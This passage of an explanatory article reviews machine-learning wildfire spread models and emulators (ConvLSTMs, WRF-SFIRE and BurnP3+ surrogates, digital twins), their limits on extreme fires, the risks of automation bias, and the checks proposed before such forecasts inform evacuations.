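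The study is more informative about the data each model needs. FARSITE requires canopy height, fuel type and fuel moisture, which many countries have not mapped. The ConvLSTMs did almost as well with a satellite greenness index in place of the detailed fuel data. FARSITE took 65 seconds and the ConvLSTMs less than a tenth of a second, but preparing the data took far longer than either, so the difference in speed mattered little.

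The choice of training fires is a drawback for evacuation decisions. Each of the 221 fires lasted at least four days, so the training data included no fast-moving grass fires that were out by the next morning.

### Emulators

A minute per run is fast enough for one forecast, but a probability map can take thousands of runs. *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations* (Lawenda, Krasicka and colleagues, 2026) used 10,584 simulated fires for one small area of Catalonia, covering three wind speeds, eight wind directions and 441 starting points. Running that many simulations one after another at FARSITE's speed on Maui would take more than a week.

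An emulator avoids most of the computation needed to run a fire simulator. Researchers run the simulator in advance, then train a neural network to produce the same output from the same inputs. Simulated fires have no missed detections or data gaps caused by clouds, and researchers can generate as many as their computing resources allow.

Lawenda and colleagues trained four networks to predict the simulated fire 30 minutes ahead. A U-Net with under half a million parameters beat two networks with more than 30 million. Another version of the U-Net, penalized in training for violating a simple equation for wind-driven movement, did no better than the plain one. The three convolutional networks were slightly but consistently less accurate when tested without retraining on a second Spanish region.

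The convolutional networks relied mainly on distance from the current fire front and little on wind, although the simulated burn pattern changed markedly with the wind. The front moves only a short way in half an hour, so guessing that nearby areas will burn works well in any wind. An emulator can therefore match its simulator closely and still predict poorly what happens if the wind changes direction.

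#### The WRF-SFIRE emulator

Shaddy and colleagues built an emulator of WRF-SFIRE that predicts when fire will reach each 25 m cell of a square 3.2 km wide over the next three hours. Its inputs are the area already burned, wind, temperature, humidity, terrain and fuel type. It does not receive fuel moisture or the state of the upper air, so the same inputs could lead to different fires. The researchers therefore designed the emulator to produce many possible outcomes.

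It does this by flow matching. During training, the researchers mix a simulated arrival-time map *Y* with a map of random noise *Z*:

$$Y_t = (1-t)\,Z + t\,Y, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network learns which way to change the mixture to move it from noise towards a plausible fire. To make a forecast, it starts from a new noise map and follows that direction from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, so each noise map gives a different fire.

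The researchers trained the emulator on 140 simulations of US fires in 2023 and tested it on another 12. It produces 200 samples of a three-hour forecast in just over a minute. For longer forecasts, it uses each result as the next starting point, and 200 samples of a 24-hour forecast take about nine minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers scored the most typical sample, the one with the smallest average distance to the others.

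| Forecast | Dice overlap with the simulator | Simulated fire found | Flagged cells that did not burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, 1,200 cases | mostly 0.8–0.9 | – | – |
| 24 hours from ignition, 12 fires | 0.87 | 85% | 7% |
| 24 hours from a fire 12 hours old, 12 fires | 0.90 | 96% | 14% |

These scores are much higher than those of next-day models on satellite data, but they measure agreement with a simulator. Suppose WRF-SFIRE correctly places 60 of the 100 cells that burn in a real fire. An emulator that reproduces 85% of the simulated fire, with its misses spread evenly, would correctly place about 51. It could find a few of the 40 cells that the simulator missed, but only by luck.

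The test was also favourable to the emulator in other ways. The emulator received weather from the same source as the simulations, so errors in the weather forecast could not lower its score. All 1,200 three-hour cases came from the 12 test fires, and the researchers used the test data to choose the final version of the network.

Extreme fires are the biggest gap in the training data. Shaddy and colleagues excluded fires that outgrew the simulator's 30 km square. About 82% of the training values for each wind component (east–west and north–south) were no more than 3 m/s (11 km/h) in either direction. A windstorm like the one that drove the Eaton Fire would be far stronger than most of the winds the network was trained on.

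The arrival times could still be very useful for evacuation if the emulator proved accurate on real fires. If a village takes three hours to clear and fire reaches it within that time in 30 of 200 samples, the estimated risk is 15%. An official would need to see all the samples, because in one test the most typical sample understated growth on the fire's western side, while others captured it. Any bias in WRF-SFIRE, such as spreading fire too slowly in a certain fuel, would also bias the probability.

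#### Canada's hazard maps

Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Natural Resources Canada built an emulator of BurnP3+. According to CCLM Portal's *BurnP3+ A Package to Explore Landscape Fire Hazard* (2025), BurnP3+ is a program that combines randomly drawn ignitions and weather with a fixed fire-growth model.

*Accelerating Wildfire Hazard Mapping Across Canada with an AI Surrogate Modelling Framework* (Abdelwahed, Olutayo and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator trained on about 22 million fires simulated by BurnP3+. The simulations covered between 20,000 and 150,000 fire seasons for each of 54 regions. From them, the emulator learned to map the chance of burning, the average intensity and the average speed of spread in cells 100 m wide. On one typical region, it ran about 806 times as fast as BurnP3+ on an ordinary processor.

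The model's burn probability is the share of simulated seasons in which a cell burned. A cell that burned in 500 of 50,000 seasons has a probability of 1%, even when a fire is burning 2 km away, because the model does not start from a live fire. News coverage nevertheless presented it as a way to predict the spread of wildfires. The map can help a town decide where to clear fuel or build a second road out years before an evacuation.

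Natural Resources Canada's *Simulation of forest fires using artificial intelligence for national hazard mapping* records a $99,000 contribution to this small project for work between October 2025 and March 2026. In *Mila, federal researchers develop AI tool to better predict wildfire behaviour* (2026), Tom Swystun, a forest modelling specialist at the department, called the results "imperfect approximations, but with high fidelity". The code and models are public, but the team restricts access to the underlying data to keep non-experts from misusing it in public safety decisions.

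#### Digital twins

A digital twin of a fire is a computer model that is updated with new observations so that it continues to match the real fire. Howard says the idea is in early development and suggests that such a model could, for instance, help show how best to deploy tanker planes. NYU Tandon's *A New Physics-informed AI Tool Aims to Predict Wildfire Spread* describes a system that its developers call a digital twin of an active wildfire. The system has shown some forecasting ability in early testing, but that is far from enough evidence that a town could rely on it.

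Frequent updating would make forecasts more accurate, because a forecast that starts from the fire's current extent has less time to diverge from the real fire. It also makes the forecast dependent on the observations. During the Eaton Fire, satellite maps of the westward movement existed but did not reach the commanders, and a digital twin without those maps would have been wrong about it too.

### What an analyst knows that the model does not

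Fire-behaviour analysts, who forecast a fire's growth for the team managing it, can use information that next-day models have no input for. They can learn from the radio that a crew has abandoned a fire line, or from a lookout that the wind on a ridge has already turned. They also know whether aircraft will fly in the morning.

Fallon gives the example that a model may have no information about residents at the end of a road who have no vehicles and need help to leave. "It only knows what we can provide to it," he told Falconer. He says AI can reduce the mental load on officials and speed up their analysis, but people have to supply the experience and make decisions about risk.

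An analyst also knows that a blank area on the map can mean the program cannot simulate fire there. Lahaina would have looked clear on a FARSITE map for this reason. Someone who doesn't know that the forecast ends at the edge of town may tell residents that the fire will stop there.

People can correct a forecast only if they have the time and information to do so. Some officials told the GAO that national forests and incident teams need more long-term fire analysts to develop and interpret the models. When one analyst covers several fires at night, their review of each map may be only a glance.

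### Trusting a forecast too much or too little

Experiments outside firefighting have found both errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event more often than students without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though their other instruments contradicted it.

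Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This held even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Neither experiment involved fire analysts, who have more training and far more at stake, so the size of the effect in a command post is unknown. But a next-day map could easily produce both errors in the same analyst. Almost none of its unflagged cells burn, so the analyst may stop checking them. About two thirds of the cells a typical model flags don't burn either, so the analyst may also learn to discount flags, including a correct one over a village.

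As a simple safeguard, analysts can write down their own forecast before they open the model's. Where the two differ, they have to look for a reason. If the agency keeps both forecasts and the final version, it can later check whether the analyst's changes made the forecast better or worse.

#### Models that an analyst can inspect

Another approach is to show the analyst how the model reached its forecast. Many researchers do this after training, using methods that estimate how much each input affected the result. Kim and colleagues used one on the Maui fires and found that rain, humidity, wind and temperature mattered most. They ran it only on cells that the networks had predicted correctly, so it does not explain why the networks failed to predict fire in other cells.

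Esparza and colleagues instead built parts of the explanation into the model. An analyst can read its separate wind and slope terms directly and compare the past fires it retrieves with the current one. This could expose a bad input. If the map shows the fire spreading east because the recorded wind was from the west, and the wind has since turned, the analyst has a specific reason to distrust the map.

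An analyst can understand these parts and they can still be wrong, as the tests of the wind term and the retrieved fires showed. Esparza and colleagues also distinguish between being readable and being correct. A persuasive explanation could even increase over-reliance, because an analyst who sees three similar fires that stayed small may feel more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Checks before a model informs evacuations

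The GAO's 2025 warnings apply directly to evacuation. Howard told Congress that AI could convey inaccurate information, which can lead to deaths, and that scarce data on rare events may limit its use in forecasting extreme fires. Agencies may hesitate to adopt models without more evidence that they work. Howard called for continued testing, including in operational environments, and for trained people to interpret the results.

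The model runs silently alongside current practice, forecasting live fires every day, but nobody acts on its forecasts. This exposes problems that do not show up in archived data, such as a satellite pass that arrives three hours late or a weather feed that fails. The agency stores each forecast with the time it became available, so that late forecasts are not later counted as timely warnings.

The trial has to be long. Suppose an agency defines a serious failure as a fire that reaches homes without the map having flagged them. If the true failure rate is *p* and fires are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* fires is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit:

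$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 30 fires without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 fires that threaten homes, more than most agencies see in several seasons, so agencies would have to pool their results. Even 300 may be too few, because fires in the same season are not fully independent.

After every fire, analysts compare the stored forecast with the best available map of where the fire went, preferably one made from aircraft. They score the simulator run and the human forecast in the same way, because the agency needs to know whether adding the model would have improved its decisions. For each community, they record whether the forecast map gave a warning, how many hours ahead, and how many other homes would have been evacuated because of it. A missed warning should be investigated even if the average score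 is good.

**Alerts for unfamiliar inputs.** Before each forecast, the software checks whether today's conditions resemble those in the training data. One standard measure is

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu),$$

where *x* lists the current inputs, μ is their average in training and Σ describes how they vary together. It gives a high value for a very strong wind, and also for an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as dry air with heavy recent rain. For a model trained mostly on light winds, the alert should come on at the start of a windstorm.

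The agency has to decide beforehand how to respond to an alert. Running the simulator several times with different winds, sending lookouts and warning a wider area would be better than simply withdrawing the map, which would leave officials with less information when the danger may be greatest. The alert cannot respond to embers or absent fire crews, because neither is among the inputs, and it can miss four hours of violent wind if the daily average is ordinary.

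On every shift, one named person should decide whether the forecast is fit to use, pass it to the officials who issue warnings and orders, and be able to take it out of service. That person needs the training to question the map and the authority to recommend an evacuation when the map is blank. A log should record the person's name, each decision and the reason for it. If nobody is responsible for a new forecast, it becomes one more message that staff could overlook at night. Los Angeles County's unclear rules on who could issue warnings and orders show what can happen without such an arrangement.
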